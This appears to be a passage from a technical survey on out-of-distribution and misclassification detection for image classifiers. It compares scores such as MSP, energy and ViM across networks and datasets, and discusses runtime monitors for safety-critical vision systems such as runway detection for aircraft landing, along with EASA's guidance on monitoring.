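A detector with a high F1 can still be worse than using no detector and accepting every image. With CLIP-ResNet-50 on renditions, energy, ViM and GradNorm all score below the 75.5% F1 from accepting every image. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2, GradNorm has an F1 of 82.5%, but accepting every image would give 84.0%.

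The results on ordinary photographs avoid this problem, because Averly and Chao measure them by the share of errors accepted. For MSP, that share falls from 63.4% with ResNet-18 to 61.7% with ResNet-50 and 60.9% with ResNet-152. This decline supports the claim, but it is small given that accuracy rises by 8.5 points over the same three networks. The newer ResNet-50 training recipe raises accuracy from 76.1% to 80.9%, but it also raises the share of errors MSP accepts from 61.7% to 66.5%.

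For novel classes, the benefit of a better classifier depends on the score. Averaged over the eight datasets, MSP accepts 50% of novel images with ResNet-18 and 49% with ViT-B/16, even though ViT-B/16 is 11 points more accurate on ordinary photographs. ViM improves from 62% to 43%. GradNorm worsens from 46% with ResNet-50 to 97% with ViT-B/16, where it accepts a larger share of novel images than of correctly classified ones.

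### Two datasets made to fool a ResNet-50

ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies with high confidence, and Averly and Chao's ResNet-50 labels 0.0% of them correctly. F1 is therefore zero for every detection score, because there are no correct predictions to accept. The share of wrong predictions accepted still ranges from 24.7% with energy to 70.9% with GradNorm, but a detector that rejected every image would make no mistakes on this dataset.

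Networks similar to ResNet-50 also do badly on these photographs. ResNet-18 labels 1.2% correctly and ResNet-152 labels 6.0%, compared with 20.8% for ViT-B/16 and 22.8% for CLIP-ResNet-50. ResNet-18 looks slightly better than ResNet-50 only because the photographs were chosen to fool ResNet-50. The rise in F1 with accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore partly reflects how much a classifier differs from ResNet-50.

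ImageNet-O causes the same problem for novel classes. It consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 accepts them as in-distribution when MSP is the score, so MSP's 100% in the table results from the selection. ViM's 79.2% is better partly because the selection didn't target ViM. Without ImageNet-O, MSP's average over the novel datasets improves from 48.6% to 41.3%, and ViM's from 52.7% to 48.9%, so MSP's lead over ViM nearly doubles.

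Both datasets are still useful for testing whether a detector can catch confident mistakes. But they can't show how often a ResNet-50 makes such mistakes, and they shouldn't count in an average used to compare the ResNet-50 with other classifiers.

### When a more accurate recipe breaks a detector

The newer ResNet-50 recipe worsens energy far more than MSP. Energy accepts 2.9% of the house numbers with the standard ResNet-50 and all of them with the newer one. With the newer model, it also accepts 98.0% of the iNaturalist images and 94.4% of the errors on ordinary photographs. It accepts 94.6% of the correctly labelled sketches and 95.4% of the misclassified ones, so the user can't rely on it to tell them apart. ViM still rejects almost every house number, and MSP accepts 20.8%.

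On renditions, the energy score has the opposite problem and accepts only 11.6% of the right answers. The different thresholds may explain part of this contrast, since the threshold for renditions comes from 200 classes and the threshold for sketches comes from all 1,000.

Averly and Chao suspected that some of the recipe's training techniques make the network overconfident, but did not test them separately. One of these techniques is label smoothing, which replaces a training label of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest with a mixture:

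target = (1 − α) · label + α/K

In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch and varied only α, the small constant that sets the strength of label smoothing. Label smoothing sometimes improved accuracy, but it consistently made maximum softmax probability (MSP) worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and larger values of α did more harm. To keep errors to 1% of accepted ImageNet images, the smoothed networks had to reject nearly all images.

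This is surprising at first, because smoothing every probability in the same way would leave their order unchanged. But a network doesn't fit all images equally well, and the training signal isn't equally strong for all of them. Let q be the true probability that the network's answer is right. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so compared with ordinary training, label smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

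α · (q − 1/K)

With α = 0.1 and a thousand classes, the push is about 0.095 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and 0.030 for one with a 30% chance. Training therefore holds back confidence about three times as strongly for good answers as for doubtful ones, which brings their scores closer together. Xia and colleagues found that rescaling the trained network's logits by their overall size largely repairs the ranking, so a user may not have to retrain.

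Label smoothing is a likely reason for MSP's decline with the newer recipe, but the experiment doesn't explain why the energy score collapsed. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found a possible explanation. Strong regularisation, including TorchVision's newer recipe and techniques that blend training images, narrowed the range of the maximum logit, so its values for known and novel images overlapped more. Scores that depend on the size of the logits worsened most.

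Their results also show that the recipe is not the only exception. Novel-class detection, averaged over 21 detectors, improved with model accuracy up to the standard ResNet-50's 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38), then declined slightly as accuracy rose further (rank correlation −0.08). GradNorm was among the scores that performed at or near their best on the standard network, which suggests that its design suits that network in particular.

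Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for networks trained with modern recipes. That advice suits detecting new classes better than it suits the model-specific rule. One such detector, which measures the distance to nearby training images, separated right from wrong answers on ordinary images with an AUROC of 63.2%, compared with 84.8% for MSP.

### Errors under shift in 2026

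*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, describes a gradual move in OOD research from detecting new classes to detecting misclassified inputs. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, provide the closest later test of the covariate-shift results. They compared 20 detectors on ImageNet classifiers by how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. Each classifier faced 77 tests, made up of 75 kinds and strengths of artificial damage plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The table shows the average AUROC for three of the classifiers, in per cent:

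| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.4 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| Maximum logit | 80.2 | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| Energy | 77.4 | 76.0 | 67.5 |
| ViM | 70.7 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| fDBD | 81.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 |
| CANARY | 85.5 | 85.8 | 84.1 |

MSP again beats the maximum logit, energy and ViM, this time on AUROC, which, unlike F1, doesn't depend on a threshold. On renditions with a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 82.4%, compared with 79.1% for energy. This ResNet-50 was more accurate than the one in the 2023 study, but the result suggests that MSP's lead in that study didn't depend only on where the threshold fell.

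fDBD, which measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes, beat MSP on renditions with ResNet-50 (83.7% against 82.4%), ViT-B/16 (85.6% against 82.7%) and Swin-B (85.3% against 82.0%). The overall averages don't show this because they mostly reflect results on artificially damaged images. A user who mainly expects drawings and paintings might prefer fDBD even though its overall average is lower.

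Averly and Chao had suggested combining MSP with another detector. CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, does this in four steps:

1. It removes the 512 main directions of variation from the feature vector, because these mostly repeat what MSP already captures.
2. It measures the distance from what remains to the hundredth-nearest training image of the predicted class, using only training images that the classifier got right.
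3. It converts both this distance and MSP into percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that a high value means a typical image.
4. It combines the two percentiles, r for the distance and m for MSP, into one score.

S(x) = w · log m + (1 − w) · log r

The weight w comes from ordinary validation images alone and lies between 0.70 and 0.95, so MSP always gets most of the weight. CANARY matched or beat MSP on the main metric in 382 of 385 tests across five classifiers, but the gains were small. The average AUROC rose by 0.08 points with ViT-B/16 and 0.9 points with EfficientNet-B4. Among the detailed results, the largest improvement on renditions was 1.9 points, with Swin-B. CANARY still misses most of the errors that MSP misses.

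Shin and Kim also test the claim about accuracy more cleanly. Across nine ImageNet classifiers, MSP's AUROC for errors on ordinary images has practically no rank correlation with accuracy (0.01). ResNet-50 is the least accurate of the nine but has the fourth-highest AUROC. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their fine-tuning, the more accurate one has the lower AUROC (85.1% accuracy and 86.5% AUROC, compared with 84.5% and 87.8%). Accuracy and AUROC do rise together within a family trained the same way. From the small ViT to the large one, accuracy rises from 81.4% to 85.8% and AUROC from 87.6% to 88.4%. The three standard ResNets in the 2023 study show a similar small gain.

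Their main metric is meant to make classifiers of different accuracy comparable. It takes the area under the risk–coverage curve and subtracts the lowest area possible at that accuracy. This removes the penalty for being inaccurate, but not all influence of accuracy. For a classifier with accuracy a, a perfect ranking has an area of (1 − a) + a · log a and a random one has 1 − a, so the random ranking's excess is

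−a · log a

For an equally useless ranking, the excess is 0.37 at 40% accuracy but only 0.15 at 5%. With ResNet-50, MSP's excess was almost the same on ImageNet-A (0.130) as on ImageNet-R (0.127), but its AUROC was 55.4% on ImageNet-A and 82.4% on ImageNet-R. Comparisons between datasets or classifiers therefore need AUROC as well.

### Choosing a score for a new classifier

Averly and Chao found no single best score for detecting novel classes with ImageNet classifiers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, reached a similar result on smaller datasets. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and on a fine-tuned ViT. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet. They used statistical tests on the rankings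 to find groups of scores that were tied for best.

MSP and other scores based on the softmax probabilities were among the best at detecting errors on ordinary images with both kinds of network. The best scores for detecting novel classes depended on the network and on how much the new images differed from the training images. With VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit worked best on the most similar images, while scores that use feature geometry, such as fDBD, did better on less similar ones. With the ViT, the best were mostly scores that measure how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions common in training, such as ViM's residual.

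They compared novel images only with ordinary images that the classifier labeled correctly, so, as in the 2023 study, detectors were not penalized for rejecting misclassified images. But none of their test sets contained covariate-shifted images of the known classes, so the analysis supports the earlier results only for the other two kinds of input.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would suit a new network without testing it on novel images. Their predictor uses eight measurements of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters and how well the class averages line up with the last layer's weights. They fitted it on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks, where it recommended about eight of the 22 scores. The best of the recommended scores closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best available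 score.

That comparison overstates the predictor's usefulness, because it counts only the best of eight recommendations, and the user doesn't know which one that is. Random lists of the same length achieved more than half of the improvement. On 47 ImageNet classifiers, random lists did about as well as the predictor, so anyone with an ImageNet classifier still has to test the scores on that classifier.

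## Runtime monitors judged by the errors they catch

Engineers who put a neural network into a drone or a surgical robot may add a runtime monitor, which checks each prediction during operation and blocks the ones that look unsafe. The system then has to manage without the prediction, for example by aborting a landing. A missed error can cause an accident, so whether the network's answer is wrong matters more than where the input came from.

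Guérin and colleagues turned this concern into a definition. The scope of a classifier f is the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = y(x)}

Here y(x) is the true label of x. A monitor should accept the inputs in D_f and reject all others, which Guérin and colleagues call out-of-model-scope. For classification, this is practically the same rule as Averly and Chao's. Guérin and colleagues posted it in 2022 and published it in 2023. They also apply it to adversarial attacks, which are almost invisible changes to an image designed to make the network fail with high confidence.

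They regard OOD detection as a proxy for this goal because they believe that what a network has learned matches what its training data contain. A proxy is useful when the real target is hard to measure, but this one is easy to measure by running the classifier on labelled images and comparing its predictions with the labels. The monitors don't have to change, because researchers can test the same score against either target.

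### Safety and availability

A monitor makes the system less safe when it accepts a wrong answer, and less available, meaning less ready to deliver a correct service, when it rejects a right one. In the brightness series described earlier, rejecting every image at factor 2 would mostly reduce availability.

Guérin and colleagues measure safety by recall, the share of the classifier's errors that the monitor rejects, and availability by precision, the share of rejected answers that were wrong. Both terms treat errors as the positive group, the reverse of their use in the last two sections. If a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 80 of them along with 120 correct answers, recall is 80% and precision is 40%.

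Their experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as ID data, with two networks for each, a DenseNet and a ResNet. They paired each ID dataset with nine OOD datasets, three of each kind:

- **New classes:** images from other datasets with no classes in common.
- **Covariate shift:** brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the ID test images.
- **Adversarial attacks:** ID test images altered by three standard methods.

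The evaluation covered 27 OOD datasets and 54 tests. It included a simulated perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image, to measure the best that OOD detection could achieve. On new classes, its precision was 100%, because every answer about a new class is wrong. Its median recall was below 93%, so in most of these tests it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on ID images. Recall and precision were both lower for covariate shift and adversarial attacks. Precision fell because the networks labelled many of those images correctly.

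The result for new classes follows from the classifier's accuracy and the mixture of images. If a share π of the images show new classes, and the classifier gets a share e of the ordinary images wrong, then

recall = π / (π + (1 − π) · e)

When a test has equal numbers of ordinary images and images from new classes, and the classifier gets 7% of the ordinary ones wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors (its recall). If the classifier gets 27% wrong, the detector catches 79%. New classes may be much rarer in use than in these tests. If they make up 1% of the images and the error rate on ordinary images is 7%, a perfect detector catches only 13% of the errors, so a real system could miss far more than the 7% missed in the test.

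Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: MSP, energy, each of these combined with ReAct, the Mahalanobis score, and a method called Outside-the-Box. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. The benefit of adding ReAct was also easier to see when monitors were judged by the classifier errors they caught. An engineer who picked a monitor from an OOD ranking could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

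### Fitting the monitor to correct answers only

Outside-the-Box records the range of each feature over the training images of a class. These ranges form a box, and the monitor rejects a new image whose features fall outside it. One unusual training image can stretch the box greatly. If a feature has the values 2, 3 and 4 on three correctly classified dogs and 9 on a dog that the classifier calls a horse, the range is 2 to 9, and the monitor accepts a new image with a value of 6. Without the misclassified dog, the range is 2 to 4, and the monitor rejects the new image.

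Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors shouldn't use misclassified training images to define what is safe. Their ResNet-34 misclassifies only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but these tend to be outliers. Leaving out such images raised mean recall over the 54 tests from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision was 0.68 both times, although a paired statistical test detected a slight decline. They tried this only on Outside-the-Box, partly because that method needs no threshold.

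### Setting a threshold for unseen threats

The other five monitors need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues chose the one that gave each monitor its best F1 score. A user could find that threshold only with labelled examples of the errors the monitor will face. The usual alternative is a cut-off that accepts 95% of ordinary images or of correct answers. This limits the loss of availability on familiar data but not the number of errors that pass, and errors caused by an unfamiliar camera fault or a new kind of object may score quite differently from errors on ordinary images.

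Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this matters. They used the same three ID datasets, the same two architectures and the same nine kinds of threat per dataset, with four monitors: MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box. Each threat took a turn as the target, the one that the monitor would meet in use. They then chose the threshold on one of four sets of images:

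| Images used to set the threshold | What the user knows in advance |
|---|---|
| ID only | Nothing about future threats |
| ID and the target threat | Exactly which threat will occur |
| ID and the eight other threats | Several threats, but not the one that will occur |
| ID, the target and the eight others | Several threats, including the one that will occur |

They evaluated every threshold on separate ID images and separate images of the target threat. They tested each of the four approaches in 216 cases, covering nine threats for each of 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor.

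The measure used to pick the threshold also mattered. Dang and colleagues first used F1, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led to a threshold so strict that the monitor rejected every image in the evaluation set. F1 can be high for a monitor that rejects everything if errors are common in the tuning images, or for one that accepts everything if correct answers are common.

They tried two remedies. One was to repeat images from the smaller group until errors and right answers were roughly balanced, and then use F1. The other was to replace F1 with the geometric mean:

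g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of right answers accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero because it accepts no correct answers. Balanced F1 led to stricter monitors than g-mean did. They caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers, so choosing between the two metrics means trading off safety against availability.

Knowing the target threat helped most, regardless of the measure. Setting the threshold with ID images and the target alone worked better than adding the eight other threats. When the set already contained those eight, adding the target made no significant difference because its images were too small a part of the set.

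When the target was unknown, the best policy was to use ID images alone and maximise g-mean. Dang and colleagues compared this with the best policy that included other threats, which used balanced F1. The ID-only policy did better on g-mean, and the two were statistically tied on F1. The ID-only policy also beat the usual 95% threshold on both measures, although that threshold rejected fewer correct answers, as expected from its design.

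Surprisingly, extra examples of failure don't help. Dang and colleagues examined one case, a Mahalanobis monitor for CIFAR-10 facing an adversarial attack. The mixture of other threats contained both unusual images that the network labelled correctly and barely altered ones that it got wrong. This spread out the scores of right and wrong answers, so the threshold was too strict with balanced F1 and too lenient with g-mean.

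These tests compare ranks over many cases, so they show which approach usually does better but not how many more errors it catches. They also cover only small images. Even so, they weaken any safety claim based on AUROC or on a threshold tuned with the test threat. The monitor is meant for threats that nobody foresaw, since an engineer who had examples of a coming threat would normally add them to the classifier's training data.

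### Three kinds of monitor for a landing aircraft

Aircraft landing shows what the trade-off looks like in an application. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in a camera image, so that other software can work out the aircraft's position. They combined three monitors that look for different problems:

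- **Operational design domain (ODD):** The ODD is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. The monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees either way.
- **OOD:** This monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of the four was extreme by the standards of the training images.
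- **Out-of-model-scope:** This monitor applied the box method to features inside the network. Dario and colleagues fitted the boxes only to correct detections, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

The first two monitors run before the network, and the third runs after it. Dario and colleagues reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input and data about it. They classify MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and ViM as out-of-model-scope monitors because these use the network's features or outputs. Their OOD monitoring results therefore cover four simple image statistics, not the detectors that OOD researchers usually study.

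The network draws a box around the runway, which never matches the true box exactly. Dario and colleagues count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 0.7 of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than about 18% of its width. With the more common threshold of 0.5, it could be shifted by up to a third. One missed runway or one false box makes the answer for the whole image wrong.

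The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that did not appear in training. The network got 20.2% of the images wrong by the monitoring measure, although its reported recall of 78.1% would imply at least 21.9%, since each image shows one runway. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images, and the last follows from them:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Right answers refused | Error rate among accepted answers |
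|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement one another and together catch about half of the errors. But they reject 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would catch errors on 8.2% of all images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors, so an accepted answer is only slightly more reliable than it would be with no monitor. Errors make up 38% of what the out-of-model-scope monitor rejects, compared with 22% for each of the other two.

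This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the conditions that the designers specified. If it rejects an image from outside those conditions that the network got right, the rejection counts as a loss of availability in the table, although the designers never promised a right answer there. For example, fog lies outside this system's stated ODD, so an ODD monitor should reject a foggy image even if the network finds the runway. This ODD monitor couldn't do so because the dataset has no weather records.

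A second experiment added fog, blur, noise and other damage to the images at three strengths. The figures are again percentages of all images:

| Damage | Errors without a monitor | OOD: errors caught | OOD: right answers refused | Out-of-model-scope: errors caught | Out-of-model-scope: right answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Brightness, mild | 28.1 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
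| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The OOD monitor caught every error in the last two rows because it rejected every image, as it did in five of the 15 tests. Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable here because such damage is rare in practice. That is reasonable for strong noise, where most answers are wrong, but harder to defend for mildly brightened images, where the monitor rejected about 80% of the correct answers.

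Under strong noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors but rejected 46% of the right answers. It probably missed so many errors because it examines features only for the boxes that the network draws. If noise hides the runway and the network draws no box, the monitor has nothing to reject. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors still reject too many right answers for use in safety-critical systems.

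### When the output is a position

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, studied a network that estimates where the four corners of the runway lie in the image. This is regression, since the output is a set of coordinates rather than a class. The condition f(x) = y(x) would almost never hold, so a scope based on errors needs a tolerance ε:

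D_f = {x : ‖f(x) − y(x)‖ ≤ ε}

The right tolerance depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses the network's output. From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. On test images, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error was 4.4. A tolerance of two pixels would therefore put nearly half of the images outside the network's scope, while a looser one would accept errors that might be dangerous.

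Valentin and colleagues define "out-of-model-scope" by the network's internal features rather than by an error tolerance. An input is outside the scope if those features lack the task-relevant content on which the network's answers normally depend. A monitor should therefore reject an accurate answer produced without that content, but it can accept an inaccurate one produced with it. This addresses a weakness of the error-based rule, which accepts answers that are right for the wrong reason, but it gives up the direct link to errors that led Guérin and colleagues to introduce the term.

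To find the relevant content, they broke down the network's description of each image patch into a few recurring components, called atoms, from a dictionary of 512. Their images came from two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery, all showing runway approaches in different visual styles. An atom that is active about equally often in all four sources counts as content, and one concentrated in one or two counts as style. For atom j, they measured this with the coefficient of variation:

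CVⱼ = standard deviation of the four activation rates / their mean

An atom active in 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% of patches has a value of 0.07, while one active in 30%, 2%, 1% and 1% has a value of about 1.5. The half of atoms with the lower values counts as content, and it included atoms that respond to runway markings, tarmac edges and the horizon.

About 82% of the weight in the network's final step fell on content atoms, which Valentin and colleagues see as evidence that the network relies on the right things. But a second network, which they trained from scratch, had a share of 80% and a mean error of 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. A high share of weight on content atoms therefore doesn't guarantee accurate positions.

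The monitor checks which atoms are active in a summary of the image. With aⱼ equal to 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, its score is

S(x) = b + Σⱼ βⱼ · aⱼ, with b ≤ 0 and every βⱼ ≥ 0

The monitor rejects images by default, and each active atom can only push the score towards acceptance. Training reduced most of the weights βⱼ to zero, leaving about 34 atoms with nonzero weights, 78% of them content atoms. The score had an AUROC of 96% for separating ordinary test images from those that should be rejected.

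The images to reject were crops with all four runway corners out of view, which made the task impossible. The result therefore shows that the monitor can detect whether the runway is in the picture, but it doesn't show whether low scores coincide with large errors in position. Valentin and colleagues also fitted the monitor to crops of the same kind, so the threat was known in advance, as in the favourable case of the threshold study. They acknowledge that a cue shared by all four image sources, such as clear skies, would wrongly count as content.

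### What European aviation guidance asks for

Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, set out objectives for monitoring in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, not advanced automation, and EASA states that it isn't yet definitive guidance. An applicant should design the system so that it can check whether

- its inputs stay within the ODD, in both the range and the distribution of their values;
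- its outputs stay within specified performance limits;
- its confidence in those outputs stays within a specified level.

The system must also record the results of these checks. The first objective combines two of Dario and colleagues' monitors, since checking range resembles their ODD monitor and checking distribution resembles their OOD monitor. The third objective requires a score and a threshold. None of the three specifies what share of the network's errors a monitor must catch, so a system could have all of these checks and still miss many errors.

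EASA's paper includes a worked example of a visual landing system for small aircraft in clear daytime weather. The system's monitoring functions check the sensors and image characteristics, decide whether to show the system's output, and signal when the pilot should abort the landing. The developers also used ODIN, the OOD detector of Liang and colleagues, to help check whether their data covered the operating conditions. The system only advises the pilot, and EASA notes that linking it to an autopilot would require engineers to consider more severe failures.

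Valentin and colleagues read the guidance as also requiring a monitor for the network's internal "situation representation". But EASA introduces that term when it discusses teamwork between people and AI systems, and the three objectives above cover only inputs, outputs and confidence. Those objectives therefore don't require monitoring internal features, though doing so may provide useful evidence for an approval.

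EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into formal rules. In response to the EU's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages, with three months for public comment.

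## Judging error detection and novelty detection together

Researchers in several areas, including runtime monitoring, study whether a user can trust a given answer. The areas differ in which inputs researchers test and how they count undetected errors.

The idea of judging error detection and novelty detection together predates deep learning. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *RCL* that researchers in the twentieth century studied both "ambiguity rejection", for inputs that could belong to several known classes, and "distance rejection", for inputs far from all of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel also treated both tasks in one paper, before the field separated them.

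### Four tasks and what they count

Misclassification detection uses only ID images. The detector should accept the images that the classifier labels correctly and reject the others, and the usual measure is the AUROC for separating the two groups. Selective classification has the same goal but evaluates the classifier and the detector together. It measures coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. A classifier that makes fewer errors therefore scores better even if its errors are no easier to detect.

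Selective classification with OOD data extends selective classification to inputs from new classes. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) weights an accepted error on a known class by β and an accepted answer about a new class by 1 − β, so the user can decide which mistake is worse. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) also adds covariate-shifted inputs and calls the result generalised selective classification.

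| Task | Right ID | Wrong ID | Right covariate-shifted | Wrong covariate-shifted | Novel-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OOD detection | Accept | Accept | Not tested | Not tested | Reject |
| Misclassification detection | Accept | Reject | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Selective classification | Accept | Reject | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Selective classification with OOD data | Accept | Reject | Not tested | Not tested | Reject |
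| Generalised selective classification | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Generalised selective classification has the same target as the model-specific rule. Averly and Chao published this target a year before Liang, Peng and Sun, who describe their framework as the first to reject all three kinds of error together. The two papers differ mainly in how they measure performance. Averly and Chao report results for each group of inputs separately, while Liang, Peng and Sun calculate coverage and risk for the whole mixture. This gives the user a single result, but one that depends on how many inputs of each kind the test contains.

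### How better novelty detection can hide worse error detection

Suppose a score gives 9 to a dog that the classifier labels correctly, 3 to a wolf, also a known class, that it mislabels as a dog, and 4 to an accordion, which is not a known class. The standard test penalises this score because the wolf ranks below the accordion. A new score that gives them 9, 8 and 4 gets a perfect result on the standard test. But a cut-off of 6 rejects both the wolf and the accordion under the old score, while under the new score it accepts the mislabelled wolf.

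Xia and Bouganis found that this happens with real detectors. They trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how well each score separated its right answers from its errors, and from images in nine novel-class datasets. The figures are AUROC in per cent:

| Score | Right answers against errors | Right answers against new classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Energy | 82.1 | 92.1 |
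| ViM | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| GradNorm | 60.2 | 85.2 |

Energy scores about one point higher than MSP at detecting new classes but more than eight points lower at detecting errors. Xia and Bouganis expected this kind of drop in error detection. Training pushes the softmax output towards the true probability of each label, so MSP should indicate fairly well whether a prediction is correct. The other scores move away from that probability to capture something else about the input.

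How much the loss matters depends on how common new classes are. The AUROC for rejecting both errors and new classes is an average of the two columns, weighted by the number of misclassified ID images and the number of new-class images. This ResNet-50 gets 19% of ID images wrong, so energy would score higher than MSP only if new classes made up more than about 60% of all inputs.

### The same conflict in training

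Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off between training methods. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used MSP as the score throughout. LogitNorm, a method designed for OOD detection, computes the training loss from logits rescaled to a constant overall length. Correctness Ranking Loss (CRL), designed for misclassification detection, trains the network to be more confident on images that it has labelled correctly more often during training. The last column comes from a test with equal numbers of errors and novel-class images, and all figures are AUROC in per cent:

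| Training | Right against wrong ID | All ID against new classes | Right ID against errors and new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| LogitNorm | 79.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| CRL | 86.9 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| RCL | 86.1 | 81.0 | 87.7 |

LogitNorm improves OOD detection by 8.9 points but barely changes the combined result, partly because it loses 5.4 points on error detection. The other reason is that the group to accept in the middle column includes the 27% of ID images that the network misclassifies. Because the last column uses an equal mixture, we can calculate how well MSP separates only the correctly classified images from new classes, which is about 82% with ordinary training and 88% with LogitNorm. By the same arithmetic, slightly more than half of LogitNorm's 8.9 points come from ranking misclassified ID images above novel ones, which doesn't help someone who wants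 to reject both.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues got mixed results from training with both losses at once, though they call it useless. With one setting, joint training slightly beat ordinary training on both error detection and novelty detection. In an experiment that varied the strength of LogitNorm, error detection was always worse than the ordinary network's.

Their own method, Reliable Continual Learning (RCL), takes a network trained with the CRL loss and fine-tunes it with the LogitNorm loss for ten epochs. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that matter most for what the network has already learned, and the final weights are an average of the starting weights and those from every epoch. Without these safeguards, fine-tuning raised OOD detection to 84.0% but lowered error detection to 84.5%, slightly below the score from ordinary training.

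The RCL results show that the conflict comes at least partly from how researchers train networks. RCL helps stronger networks less. A wider network trained on CIFAR-10 with another error-detection method already had a combined AUROC of 96.7%, and adding RCL did not change that figure. None of these tests includes covariate-shifted images.

### Testing against more kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues object that OOD tests ignore whether the classifier is right. They also point out that what counts as an outlier under covariate shift is a matter of opinion. They dislike the term "near-OOD" because a blurred photograph of a known class is nearer to the training data than any new class.

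Their example is a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. It may fail on an ordinary ape, a corrupted photograph of one, an ape of a kind missing from the training data, a meerkat or a house number. They built tests for all of these kinds of failure from six datasets, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. The table shows the area under the risk–coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer on the CIFAR-100 tests. Lower is better:

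| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 253 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

MSP is best in the first three rows, where every image belongs to a known class. The other two scores do better on most new classes, but on new animals in the wildlife photographs Mahalanobis did worse than MSP (360 against 267). Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat the plain softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. In some tests the best baseline was a variant that averages 50 softmax outputs, each computed with random parts of the network switched off.

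They also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17, so all such images get the same maximum score. This happened to 82% of the transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some of a new score's lead over MSP on a modern transformer may therefore come from rounding, unless the researchers ruled that out.

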